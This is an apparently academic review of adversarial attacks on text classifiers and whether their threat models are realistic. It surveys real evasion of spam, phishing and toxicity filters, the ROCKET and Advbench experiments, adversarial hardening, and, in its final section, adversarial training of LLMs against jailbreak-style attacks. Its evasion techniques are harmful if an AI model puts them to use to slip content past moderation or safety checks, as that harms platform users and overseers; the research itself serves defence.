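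NLP may reward scale as well as novelty. Lent and colleagues describe a field that places immense value on scale, where researchers feel pressure to test more and more models and languages. They use this to explain why disclosure is difficult, since nobody can automate a careful conversation with dozens of companies. The same pressure could also help explain the choice of tasks. A researcher can download seven sentiment and entailment datasets and run an attack on them in the time it takes to understand how one spam operation works. On this account, sentiment analysis is popular mainly because it's convenient and makes results easy to compare, rather than because researchers love new methods.

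Published papers show what got through review, but not why a field is full of new methods. Reviewers may demand them, researchers may enjoy inventing them, or papers about real scenarios may have been rejected and gone to other conferences.

### A matched survey

A survey could settle the matter by comparing papers from both fields that attack models that read text. The researchers would go through the full proceedings of the main NLP and security conferences for the same years, as Apruzzese and colleagues did for security, instead of using search terms such as "security" that favour one kind of paper. They would treat general AI conferences as a third group, since two of the 11 papers in the original table came from AAAI. They would count attacks on chatbots separately, because these have different targets and are much more recent.

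Each security paper would then have one or more matches from the NLP conferences, published in the same year and studying the same kind of attack. Without this matching, a surge of backdoor papers in one field, or a general improvement over time, could look like a difference in values.

Coders would read the papers with the names, affiliations and conference removed. Experienced readers may still recognise a famous paper, but most would be harder to place. The coders would answer questions like these:

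| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| Does the paper claim a security purpose? | The criticism applies only to papers that do |
| Who would gain from the model's error, and what? | The name of a task does not reveal this |
| Could that person have the access and make the queries that the attack needs? | A security task can come with an unrealistic attacker |
| Does the altered text still do what the attacker needs? | A spam message with a broken link fails |
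| Did the researchers test a deployed system? | This allows comparison with the 20% in the 88-paper review |
| What does the paper offer as new: a method, a threat model, an application or a finding? | Both fields may value novelty of different kinds |

Two people should answer every question independently, and the survey should report how far they agree beyond chance. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

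$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of papers on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck. Suppose each coder decides that 27% of the papers have a plausible attacker. Two coders who assigned that label at random would still agree on about 61% of papers, mostly by both answering no. Agreement on 85% would then give a kappa of only 0.62, which is respectable but leaves plenty of room for argument about individual papers.

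The number of papers is the main practical difficulty. Even if a second table of 11 security papers had shown eight with a security task, against three in NLP, a standard test (Fisher's exact test) would give a gap at least that large about 9% of the time by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, a survey needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

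papers from each field. If 30% of NLP attacks and 50% of security attacks had a plausible attacker, $n$ would be about 90. The NLP conferences could probably supply that many. The four security conferences produced only a handful of papers on fooling text models in three years, so the survey would have to cover a longer period and include smaller security conferences. With 30 security papers and 200 from NLP, it could reliably detect only a gap of around 27 percentage points.

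The most informative comparison would be among papers that claim a security purpose. Chen and colleagues would be right about the difference between the fields if such papers named a plausible attacker much less often at NLP conferences than at security conferences. If a similarly small share named one in both fields, the criticism would still be valid, but it would also apply to security researchers. If the fields differed only among papers that make no security claim, the NLP papers would not be at fault, because a robustness test doesn't need an attacker.

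Finding out what reviewers reward would require an experiment, though it would take much less work than reading several hundred papers. Researchers could write two versions of the same paper summary, one that stresses a new search method and one that stresses a real spam operation, and randomly assign them to reviewers from both fields. If NLP reviewers scored the first version higher and security reviewers scored the second higher, that would be direct evidence for the difference in values that Chen and colleagues describe.

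## What attackers of deployed systems have been seen to do

Researchers who call an attack realistic are making a claim about what real attackers do, and there is little evidence for such claims. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The search term "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Raff and colleagues also found only limited evidence of real attacks when they reviewed the literature. Companies' own records and online posts provide more evidence.

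### Facebook's four layers

Researchers who study spam on social media usually picture a single classifier that reads a post, blocks or allows it, and lets the writer see the result. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner Meta, describe something quite different. A spam post on Facebook has to get through four layers of defence:

- *Automation* looks for actions by scripts and bots.
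- *Access* checks whether the account is fake or stolen, or got its permission to post in some other illegitimate way.
- *Activity* looks for accounts that behave unlike ordinary users, for example by acting unusually fast.
- *Application* examines the content itself for things like nudity or hate speech.

An attack that needs hundreds of queries normally runs as a program that submits one version of a post after another. The automation layer looks for this behavior regardless of what the posts say, so the attack fails before the text classifier matters. An attacker who works slowly and by hand might avoid this first layer, but would still need accounts that survive the next two.

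The attacker also learns less from each attempt than decision-based access implies. Blocked users usually can't tell which layer blocked them. Facebook may remove the post, ban the account, show a test for bots or wait, and the same post can get different responses at different times. A weak sign of abuse in one layer can lower the account's posting limit in another. Attacks on text treat the system's response as a function of the text, $f(x)$, but on Facebook it is closer to $f(x, a, t)$, where $a$ is the account's history and $t$ is the time. If one version of a post fails and the next gets through, the edit may not be the reason.

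The company is describing its own system here, and it gives no figures for how much each layer stops. The text classifier is still relevant, because Apruzzese and colleagues expect most violations that reach the last layer to be small in scale and to come from real users. The person posting abuse in the example from Chen and colleagues fits that description well, since they have an ordinary account and type by hand.

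### A month of doubtful phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues also asked a security company whether it saw adversarial examples in practice. The company's phishing detector compares the appearance of web pages with that of the sites they may be imitating, and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites and marked 9,174 as uncertain.

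Two of the researchers searched these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after inspecting about 4,600 pages. The other 98% had confused the detector for more ordinary reasons, such as a company's new logo.

The 100 pages used simple visual tricks that don't require computing gradients. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Many pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used similar ones for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

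A picture doesn't show how somebody made it, so an attacker who blurred a logo could have chosen to do so by guessing or by calculation. The researchers think guessing is much more likely because it takes little effort and works.

The analysts also would not have seen any adversarial example good enough for the detector to confidently accept as legitimate, because the detector sent them only the pages it was unsure about.

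In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran detectors from the research literature on a much larger set of about 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Simple changes, such as a missing or recoloured logo, again caused many of the failures. Ji and colleagues also describe some pages as attacking the detectors' pipelines, for example by leaving out the login form that a detector expects. But the phishers probably never faced these detectors, and a page can defeat a detector by accident. The failures are therefore better evidence of the detectors' weaknesses than of the phishers' intentions.

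A phisher also has to fool the victim. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 470 people web pages that included some of the 100 pages above. Participants recognised the ones from that set as phishing more easily than ordinary phishing pages, though they were probably more alert than usual because the researchers had told them to look for phishing. The changes that got the pages past the detector seem to have made them less convincing to people.

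Yuan, Hao and colleagues also made four kinds of evasive phishing page. All but the kind with added typing errors deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing did. Real phishers may therefore have had better options than the ones they chose, although the researchers' pages only had to evade a detector they had built themselves.

### The price of 320 queries

A contest in 2021 gives a rare view of how skilled people attack a detector when somebody records their attempts. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the code of each one so that it looked the same in a browser but got past seven detectors. The detectors returned a probability of phishing, so this was score-based access, and a page passed if the probability was below 0.1. Equal scores were ranked by number of queries. Four teams got a perfect score in the 42 days allowed:

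| Place | Queries | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two scientists from the security company Kaspersky; last submission on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | First submission on day 31, last on day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person; first submission on day 5, last on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated; submissions from day 17 to day 42 |

By query count, the usual measure in research, the winners had the cheapest attack. But Apruzzese and colleagues point out that two people took 42 days over it, while the third-placed entrant finished alone in 12. With working time included, as they recommend, the cost is

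$$\text{cost} = w\,T + c_0\,Q$$

Here $T$ is the number of person-days, $w$ the cost of one, $Q$ the number of queries and $c_0$ the cost of each. If everyone worked throughout, the winners spent 84 person-days and the third-placed entrant 12. The winners saved 288 queries for 72 extra days of work, which is worthwhile only if

$$c_0 > \frac{72}{288}\,w = \frac{w}{4}$$

Each query would have to take as much effort as a quarter of a day's work. Nobody recorded how many hours the contestants worked, and the winners may have done very little before their first submission on day 31. The real gap could be much smaller, but there is no way to tell from the query count.

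The scoring rule also shaped the results. The third-placed entrant's 608 queries were on a public leaderboard from day 12, so later teams knew they had to use fewer. The winners wrote that they had first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but gave up the idea after seeing a rival's score of 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account because that score appeared only on day 41. They still think the winners might have copied the detectors if there had been no leaderboard.

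The fourth-placed team's attack used the most queries of the four but probably took the least human effort. It might be the best of the four against a service that allows unlimited free queries, and the worst against Facebook's automation layer. A researcher therefore can't report how hard an attack is to carry out without saying which system it targets.

The top three teams relied on their knowledge of how web pages work. Similarly, the winning attackers in a malware contest the year before used a known, simple way of repackaging malicious programs. Their samples evaded every detector, including one with a defence against repeated queries.

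### What companies let outsiders do

Another way to judge realism is to ask how often an attacker would have the access a paper assumes. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked whether outsiders could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs, then compared the answers with the access that six well-studied attacks require. The table splits evasion into its white-box and black-box forms.

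| Attack | What an outsider needs | Respondents whose system allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion, white-box | The model, and a way to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | A way to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Poisoning | The training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoors | The training data, and a way to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Copying the model | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Finding out whether a record was in the training data | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
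| Inferring general properties of the training data | The model's parameters | 4.8% |

Every attack was possible against at least one system, but white-box evasion was possible against only about one in 25. The poisoning figure counts only direct access to training data, but many companies also train on public data, which an attacker could tamper with at its source.

Grosse and colleagues also think research often assumes attackers can make too many queries. Of 11 black-box evasion papers in an earlier review, eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and two described attacks that needed fewer than 100. Among the respondents, 36.5% allowed no queries, 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and 4.8% set a limit between 100 and 1,000. Another 15.6% had no limit.

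An attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, so the mismatch is less serious than it seems. The higher categories together account for about 24% of respondents. Reducing the same attack to a handful of queries would bring in up to 20% more. That is a good practical reason to work on low query counts, even though the contest shows that query counts are a poor measure of effort.

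These figures measure opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, and respondents could report only the ways into their systems that they knew about. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be larger. The survey also covered all kinds of AI, including systems in healthcare and car-making that no outsider uses. A comment filter has to accept text from anybody, so the average probably understates its exposure to black-box attacks. White-box access to such a filter, however, may well be as rare as the survey suggests.

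### Illicit adverts on Chinese social media

*Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) is one of the studies of illicit advertising that Chen and colleagues draw on. It concerns images, but it comes close to their argument about text. Advertisers on the Chinese platforms Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo were posting pornographic pictures with contact details for illegal services. The advertisers had to hide the content from automatic detectors while keeping it recognisable to customers.

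The researchers built a tool that looks for the least disguised part of a picture, and ran it on about four million images. It found 4,353 adverts that escaped at least one of four widely used detectors, and 35.6% of these adverts escaped all four. The disguises were easy to see, with noise added to nearly half the images, something covering part of the picture in about a third, and a quarter rotated.

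Yuan, Tang and colleagues then looked for the kind of adversarial example that researchers usually study, with changes almost too small to notice, and found none. To check that their tool wasn't missing them, they used a gradient method to make 200 such images that evaded one of the detectors, and the tool caught 196. This is a stronger test than anything in the phishing study, but the researchers only counted an image if it evaded all four detectors, while an advertiser on Baidu's forum might need to evade only Baidu's.

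The records also show that the advertisers put their effort into making many versions of the same advert. In one campaign, 1,238 of 1,325 adverts were variants of a single picture with different disguises. This fits the view of Konstantin Berlin at Sophos that the hard part of an attack is producing many varied copies. Posting in volume carried a much higher risk of losing accounts on Baidu than on Weibo: Baidu had removed 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts involved by the end of August 2018, while 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

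The captions give some direct evidence about text. More than 200 of the adverts replaced sensitive words with slang, emoji or words that sound alike. For instance, "penguin" stood for the messaging service QQ, which has a penguin as its logo. A synonym attack wouldn't find this substitution, because only people who know the logo would connect the two words. The researchers don't know how common such adverts are outside China, which has stricter rules on explicit content than many countries.

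### Misspellings and coded words

Written evasion has left a much larger record. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collected over 600,000 unusual spellings from 18 million sentences written online, by grouping words that sound alike. It also checked whether the spellings that published attacks produce appear in real comments. The table gives the share that did, for offensive words only. VIPER is an attack that swaps in accented letters, and ANTHRO is the paper's own attack.

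| Attack | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

ANTHRO was bound to do well because it takes its spellings from what people have written. The Reddit test was small, with only 31 spellings each for VIPER and DeepWordBug, but the news test used thousands of spellings and 34 million comments, and almost none of the spellings from those two attacks appeared there. Chen and colleagues may be right to expect that real users prefer changing characters to swapping synonyms, but a character-level attack can still produce spellings that real users rarely write.

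ANTHRO isn't wholly realistic either. Its spellings come from real commenters, but it tries them and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most, which requires a researcher's access to its scores.

People write "democRATs" as an insult and repeat letters for emphasis, so an odd spelling does not show that its writer wanted to get past a filter. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) therefore separates a *perturbation*, which is any altered spelling, from an adversarial example, which has to fool a model. Altered spellings can fool a model whatever the writer intended. *NoisyHate* (Ye and Le, 2023) found that toxic comments with human-written misspellings fooled BERT, RoBERTa and Perspective API.

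Whether someone altered a text on purpose is easier to judge in context. For *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023), annotators read real users' messages and picked out 240 images of toxic text that someone appeared to have altered deliberately to escape moderation. The researchers sorted the alterations into 21 methods, a much wider range than any single published attack uses.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested coded language at five strengths, using misinformation about COVID-19. Heavier coding made a text harder to detect but also harder to understand, which suggests why a writer might choose the mildest disguise that works. The study used language models in place of both moderators and readers, so it doesn't show at what point human readers would stop understanding.

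### People who answer back to a filter

The clearest record of deliberate evasion in text comes from Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded about two million public chat messages from four games. Roblox's filter replaces disallowed words with hash signs, so the researchers could see when it had acted and which messages came next. They followed 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked.

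These users rewrote their messages by hand, usually straight away. The most common method in the sample was to spread a message over several lines. Standard attacks on text don't include this method, because they edit each input separately. Users also respelled words, used code words, or tried one variant after another to see what got through.

The users' behaviour supports Chen and colleagues on several points. The users had no scores or gradients, made only a few attempts, and didn't care if the tampering showed. But their access doesn't quite fit the decision-based model, because a filter that masks single words shows the writer which word to change. Failure also had little consequence for these users, who carried on chatting after many masked messages, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues assume that a flagged query is far worse for the attacker than an ordinary one.

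### The attackers nobody notices

Most of this evidence comes from attackers who were noticed, and they may be the less skilled ones. The Roblox researchers chose users with at least seven masked messages, so their 94 users could not include anyone who got every message past the filter. Ji and colleagues kept only groups of more than 20 similar-looking phishing pages, which would exclude a careful attack on a single victim.

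The effect can be very large. Let $s$ be the share of attacks that are sophisticated, $d_s$ the chance that somebody notices one of these, and $d_c$ the chance that somebody notices a crude one. The share of sophisticated attacks among those noticed is

$$\frac{s\,d_s}{s\,d_s + (1-s)\,d_c}$$

Researchers can't tell from a collection of crude attacks whether unseen attackers matter, because defenders may miss most sophisticated attacks. Suppose hypothetically that 10% of attacks are sophisticated, and that defenders notice 1% of those and half of the crude ones. Only about 0.2% of the noticed attacks would then be sophisticated. A researcher who examined 100 noticed attacks would have an 80% chance of finding no sophisticated ones, even with a perfect way of telling the two kinds apart.

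Some of the studies partly avoid this problem. The contest organisers had records of the successful attacks as well as the failures, and the most successful teams still relied mainly on expertise and guesswork, although the teams couldn't have used the detectors' gradients directly because they had no access to them. Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched images that were still online, including many that would have escaped every common detector, and those were crude too.

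Kaushik and colleagues did something similar for text. They used a language model to search for harmful conversations that Roblox's filter had missed, and checked samples by hand. Much of what they found was undisguised. The filter caught explicit words but missed harm that only became clear over several messages, such as an adult gradually winning a child's trust. In a test, the language model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe messages, so subtler cases probably remain. But an attacker who escapes notice isn't necessarily skilled, and may never have had to evade anything.

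## Whether a different threat model changes the results

The dispute over threat models would be mostly about wording if the same attacks performed best and the same defences worked whichever attacker researchers assumed. In 2022, Chen and colleagues provided some evidence on this by rerunning published attacks under the threat model they recommended. Other researchers have asked whether a model trained on unrealistic attacks can withstand realistic ones.

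### Advbench and ROCKET

The 2022 experiments used *Advbench*, Chen and colleagues' collection of security datasets. It covers five tasks with two datasets each: detecting misinformation (such as hoaxes and satire), disinformation (fake or unverified product reviews), toxic comments, spam, and sensitive information in company emails. They attacked BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018. Before the attacks, the model correctly classified 92.1% to 99.7% of the texts, depending on the dataset.

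Chen and colleagues ran five published attacks. Four of them (TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and SememePSO) replace words. The fifth, DeepWordBug, alters characters, and the researchers ran it at two strengths. Every attack had access only to the classifier's decisions.

They compared these with ROCKET, a simple attack of their own that makes crude character edits and adds irrelevant words, without a language model or a database of synonyms. Its rules came from real users' posts, practitioners' experience, competition reports, earlier papers and the researchers' intuition, so it only approximates what real attackers do.

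The table shows the results on HSOL, a set of tweets that average 14 words, where the attacker wants hate speech to pass as harmless. For validity, three people compared each altered text with its original. They gave it 2 if it fully kept the abusive meaning, 1 if it was ambiguous and 0 if the meaning was lost. The last column is a rough estimate of how often an attack gets past the classifier with its message intact:

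$$\text{adjusted success} = \text{attack success rate} \times \frac{\text{average validity}}{2}$$

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Validity (out of 2) | Adjusted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, stronger | 85.4% | 21.7 | 1.03 | 44% |
| ROCKET | 72.4% | 18.5 | 1.98 | 72% |
| SememePSO | 66.9% | 233.1 | 0.69 | 23% |
| BERT-Attack | 56.8% | 139.1 | 0.35 | 10% |
| DeepWordBug, weaker | 56.4% | 21.4 | 1.45 | 41% |
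| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78.5 | 0.87 | 5% |
| PWWS | 9.9% | 107.2 | 0.94 | 5% |

The ranking changes a good deal. DeepWordBug's stronger setting has the highest success rate, but ROCKET ranks first once validity is counted. BERT-Attack and the weaker DeepWordBug setting fool the classifier almost equally often, but the DeepWordBug setting conveys the abuse about four times as often.

The adjustment has two weaknesses. It uses validity scores averaged over HSOL and a second toxicity dataset, Jigsaw2018, so the scores for HSOL alone may differ. It also treats an ambiguous text as half a success, so an average of 1.03 could mean that half the texts fully kept their meaning and half lost it, or that nearly all were ambiguous. If we count only texts that fully kept their meaning, DeepWordBug's stronger setting can't exceed 44%, while ROCKET gets at least 71%. If ambiguous texts also count as successes,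 DeepWordBug could reach 85% and stay in first place. BERT-Attack does badly either way, because at most 35% of its texts kept even some of the abuse.

A survey of readers by Dyrmishi and colleagues independently supports the idea that no attack is best for every purpose. Six of the nine word-substitution attacks were on the *Pareto front*: for each of them, no other attack did at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. For instance, one attack was best at keeping the label, while another introduced the fewest grammar errors.

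### How much the classifier's scores matter

Chen and colleagues report that all the published attacks did worse than in the papers that introduced them. They attribute this to the decision-based setting and the distinctive features of the security tasks, but they didn't repeat the attacks on the same classifiers while giving the attacks access to confidence scores, so their experiment can't separate these causes.

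TextFooler's low success rate on HSOL, 10.4%, suggests that access matters a lot, because its usual way of ranking words needs the classifier's confidence. *HateBench* (2025) tested attacks on several hate-speech detectors using abuse written by language models. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated the tests, and TextFooler succeeded in 96.5% of its attempts against a moderation service, with 296 queries. The detectors and texts also differed from those in the HSOL test, so access may explain only part of the gap.

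### Where ROCKET loses

By success rate alone, ROCKET comes first on only four of the ten datasets, BERT-Attack on five, and DeepWordBug on one. BERT-Attack even beats ROCKET on both datasets of sensitive information, by 90.3% to 84.5% on one and 92.4% to 82.0% on the other.

Validity matters here too, but Chen and colleagues had people rate it for only two tasks, toxicity and disinformation. ROCKET has the highest success rate on two of the four datasets for those tasks, and the highest validity-adjusted rate on all four. On one set of product reviews, BERT-Attack succeeded 43.0% of the time and ROCKET 38.7%, but their adjusted rates are 10% and 34%. Nobody rated validity for sensitive information, so it isn't clear which attack would be more useful to someone leaking company secrets.

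ROCKET didn't always preserve meaning best, either. On disinformation, both settings of DeepWordBug scored a perfect 2.00 for validity, compared with 1.78 for ROCKET, but ROCKET fooled the classifier more often. ROCKET also made the fewest queries on six of the ten datasets, and DeepWordBug did on the other four.

The attacks nearly always failed on spam. The highest success rate was 2.2% on one spam dataset, by BERT-Attack, and 6.5% on the other, by ROCKET. The attacks also did badly on misinformation, except that BERT-Attack succeeded on 30.6% of one dataset, using about 5,100 queries per text.

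Chen and colleagues attribute these failures partly to the classifier's high accuracy. Text length may also have contributed, because a few edits are less likely to change the classification of a long text. The spam and misinformation texts average about 300 words or more, while those in the other six datasets average about 100 or fewer. Another possible factor is that the two classes often came from different sources. One spam dataset pairs spam with the emails of employees at Enron, an American energy company. A classifier could do well on it by recognising Enron's office correspondence, and the watch seller from earlier would then have to make an advertisement resemble that correspondence. The low success rates therefore don't show that real spam filters are nearly impossible to fool.

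Newer models may also resist altered spam. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) tested language models on spam text messages with altered characters and words and found that GPT-4 was highly resilient without any training for the task.

### How realistic ROCKET is

On HSOL, ROCKET's average edit distance was 1,083 characters, compared with 11 for TextFooler. The edit distance between two texts can't be greater than the length of the longer one, so the altered tweets must have averaged over 1,000 characters, while the limit for an ordinary tweet in 2022 was 280. People who post abuse may well use tricks like ROCKET's, but they couldn't have posted most of these texts on Twitter.

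The altered tweets also had about 45 more grammar errors each than the originals, which Chen and colleagues consider an acceptable tradeoff. Measured by perplexity, though, the tweets had become more fluent. The researchers suspect this is because language models have seen a lot of informal writing. A simpler explanation is that a long run of repeated words is easy to predict.

Chen and colleagues also tuned ROCKET separately for each task, choosing the settings that fooled the classifier and preserved the meaning well. The 18.5 queries per tweet don't include this tuning. A commenter who wanted an equally good attack would have to tune it on the live site.

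The experiments cover only one kind of classifier and include human ratings for only two of the five tasks, and the critics designed and tuned the winning attack, ROCKET, themselves. The results still show that the choice between published attacks can depend on whether the attack has to preserve the message's meaning. BERT-Attack's poor validity on toxic comments doesn't depend on ROCKET.

### A defence against the wrong attack

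Chen and colleagues also tested a leading defence of the time, which Mozes and colleagues published in 2021. Synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. The defence uses word frequencies in the training data to find such replacements and swaps them for more common words. A text counts as restored if this undoes a successful attack.

On HSOL, the defence restored 88% of PWWS's examples, 85% of TextFooler's and 80% of SememePSO's, but only 13% of ROCKET's and between 1% and 6% of DeepWordBug's. A researcher who tested it only on PWWS would think it had largely solved the problem, even though it would do very little for a site where users misspell insults.

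The defence's results do not divide neatly between word and character attacks, and they also depend on the data. BERT-Attack replaces words too, but the defence restored only 17% of its examples on HSOL. On a set of computer-generated reviews, the defence restored fewer than 10% of each attack's examples, and 5% of PWWS's.

A different defence gives nearly the opposite result. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) ran successful adversarial examples through a proofreading tool. Correcting the spelling stopped 87.4% of DeepWordBug's examples but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. Chen and colleagues didn't test spelling correction, although it is an obvious response to altered characters. Spelling correction wouldn't remove the irrelevant words that ROCKET adds, so it might work less well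 against ROCKET than against DeepWordBug.

### Training on unrealistic attacks

Developers often defend a model by *adversarial hardening*, training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Realistic examples can be slow to produce. In the hardening study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, a realistic attack on a malware detector took about 45 seconds per example because each altered program had to keep working. A generic gradient attack, which only changed the numbers that describe the program, took 0.002 seconds. If the generic examples protected models equally well, developers would have much less reason to care whether an attack was realistic.

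The researchers tested this in text classification, malware detection and the detection of botnets (networks of hijacked computers). For text, they trained one version of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, to resist DeepWordBug and another to resist TextFooler. They then attacked both versions with TextFooler and with PWWS, which neither had trained on. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that each model classified correctly.

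| Task | Attack in the test | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 |
| News topics | PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 |
| Botnet: Neris | FENCE | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Rbot | FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet: Virut | FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

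FENCE changes network traffic only in ways that are possible on a real network, and AIMED alters working malware. Hardening models with unrealistic examples gave full protection against botnets, partial protection on text and almost none against malware. Hardening the text classifiers for four times as long brought no lasting gain, and neither did increasing the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000.

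The unrealistic malware examples failed to harden the model, and so did examples from an attack that satisfied every file-format rule the researchers had written down. After hardening with these rule-following examples, the model correctly classified 75.8% of AIMED's examples, slightly fewer than with no hardening. The rules don't capture everything that determines whether someone can build a working program.

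To explain the differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared the directions in which the two kinds of attack moved an example. For an original $x$, an unrealistic version $x_u$ and a realistic version $x_r$, the similarity is

$$\cos = \frac{(x_u - x)\cdot(x_r - x)}{\lVert x_u - x\rVert \; \lVert x_r - x\rVert}$$

The average similarity between the directions of the two attacks' changes was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, about 0.9 for text and 0.39 for malware, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the botnet data, both attacks made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one network port. Training against an unrealistic attack that takes little compute may therefore help defend against a realistic one, provided both exploit the same weakness.

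Direction can't be the whole explanation, because text scored about as high as botnets but got much less protection. The researchers found that TextFooler's examples were more varied than DeepWordBug's, so DeepWordBug missed some weaknesses. With only three domains, this is more a reasonable hypothesis than an established rule.

### Which text attack is the realistic one

The hardening study labels TextFooler and PWWS realistic and DeepWordBug unrealistic. Chen and colleagues would label them almost the opposite way. Dyrmishi and colleagues call a text attack realistic if it preserves meaning and grammar, stays close to the original and doesn't look suspicious. They support this with the proofreading test. Chen and colleagues call an attack realistic if an ordinary person would plausibly use it.

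The survey Dyrmishi led a year later makes the labels harder to defend. Readers suspected 61.5% of TextFooler's texts of being computer-altered, compared with 21.4% of the originals, and gave it an average of only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving meaning.

The text results therefore cover training on character edits to resist synonym swaps. A person posting abuse may instead use misspellings against a model trained on synonym swaps. The study didn't test that combination, and hardening may not work equally well in both directions.

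Le and colleagues came closer to an experiment that would be useful to a comment site by training a BERT classifier on misspellings written by real people. The classifier handled human-written variants of toxic words better than Perspective API did. But Perspective is a different model with different training, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using human misspellings instead of artificial ones. Ye and Le warn that artificial edits don't necessarily capture all the traits of human ones, which is a good reason to compare training on each kind directly.

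### Later tests on malware and toxic comments

The malware result has held up on a commercial product. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) hardened a model from a widely used antivirus program that reads reports of what a program does when run in a safe environment. Their attack could make only changes that a working program could produce, up to 1,000 per report. It succeeded 73.8% of the time against the original model and 72.2% after hardening with gradient-based examples. After hardening with examples made with feasible changes, it never succeeded, even though the researchers trained a new attacker for the final test. Accuracy on unaltered programs stayed at about 99%.

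That success applies to the changes the researchers allowed, and a criminal might find others. To keep the changes realistic without rebuilding and rerunning each program, the researchers edited the reports and allowed only edits that a real program could cause. Hardening took about 45 hours on average, compared with an estimated seven years for the full process.

Another security task had a result more like the one for botnets. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) studied classifiers that recognise the web addresses malware generates automatically. The researchers trained one classifier on *embedding vectors*, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model, after changing them in ways that matched no real address. This made it more resistant to all but one of the families of attacks that had been converted into usable addresses. When they trained on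 actual adversarial addresses, at least one attack still succeeded every time.

Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) tested in *TaeBench* whether low-quality adversarial examples make adversarial training less effective for toxic comment detectors. They generated about 937,000 examples with 25 versions of published attacks. After they removed duplicates, poor grammar, unnatural text and comments that were no longer toxic, 28% remained. They then trained a DistilBERT detector on either unfiltered or filtered examples and attacked it with filtered ones. The attack success rate fell from 75.0% to 16.6% after training on unfiltered examples and to 14.6% after training on filtered ones. On a second detector, unfiltered examples worked very slightly better.

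So validity can matter a great deal when researchers rank attacks but hardly at all when they train on them. One reason it made little difference in training may be that most of the labels were already right, since people judged 88.5% of the unfiltered examples to be toxic. The training and test examples came from the same attacks, so these results don't show how the detectors would handle a new kind of evasion.

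The attacker's goal changed the results more. When Zhu and colleagues hardened the second detector only against an attacker who wants toxic comments to pass, it wrongly flagged 23.0% of altered harmless comments, up from 1.6%. Adding a balanced set of altered harmless comments to the training data reduced this to 4.0%, with almost no loss of protection. A developer who tests only against a precise threat model can overlook honest users.

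The threat model can also change which detector looks best. On altered comments from Wikipedia discussions, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, missed 77.2% of the toxic ones but wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the harmless ones. NeMo Guardrails, which used GPT-3.5, missed 8.9% and wrongly flagged 60.3%. NeMo Guardrails is much harder for an abusive poster to get past, but a forum that used it would block many harmless comments.

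### Hardening larger language models

Researchers have asked the same question about large language models, where an attack succeeds if it gets the model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that producing text attacks throughout training often takes too much computation. Changing the embedding vectors directly takes less computation, but most of the altered vectors don't correspond to any text, so no user could type them.

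*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, 2024) reported that training on altered vectors made five models substantially more robust to three kinds of text attack. *MixAT* (2025) used more kinds of attack and a stricter measure, the percentage of 40 harmful requests for which at least one attack worked (lower is better). It compared training on altered vectors, training on persuasive rewordings, and a combination that altered the vectors of both original and reworded requests.

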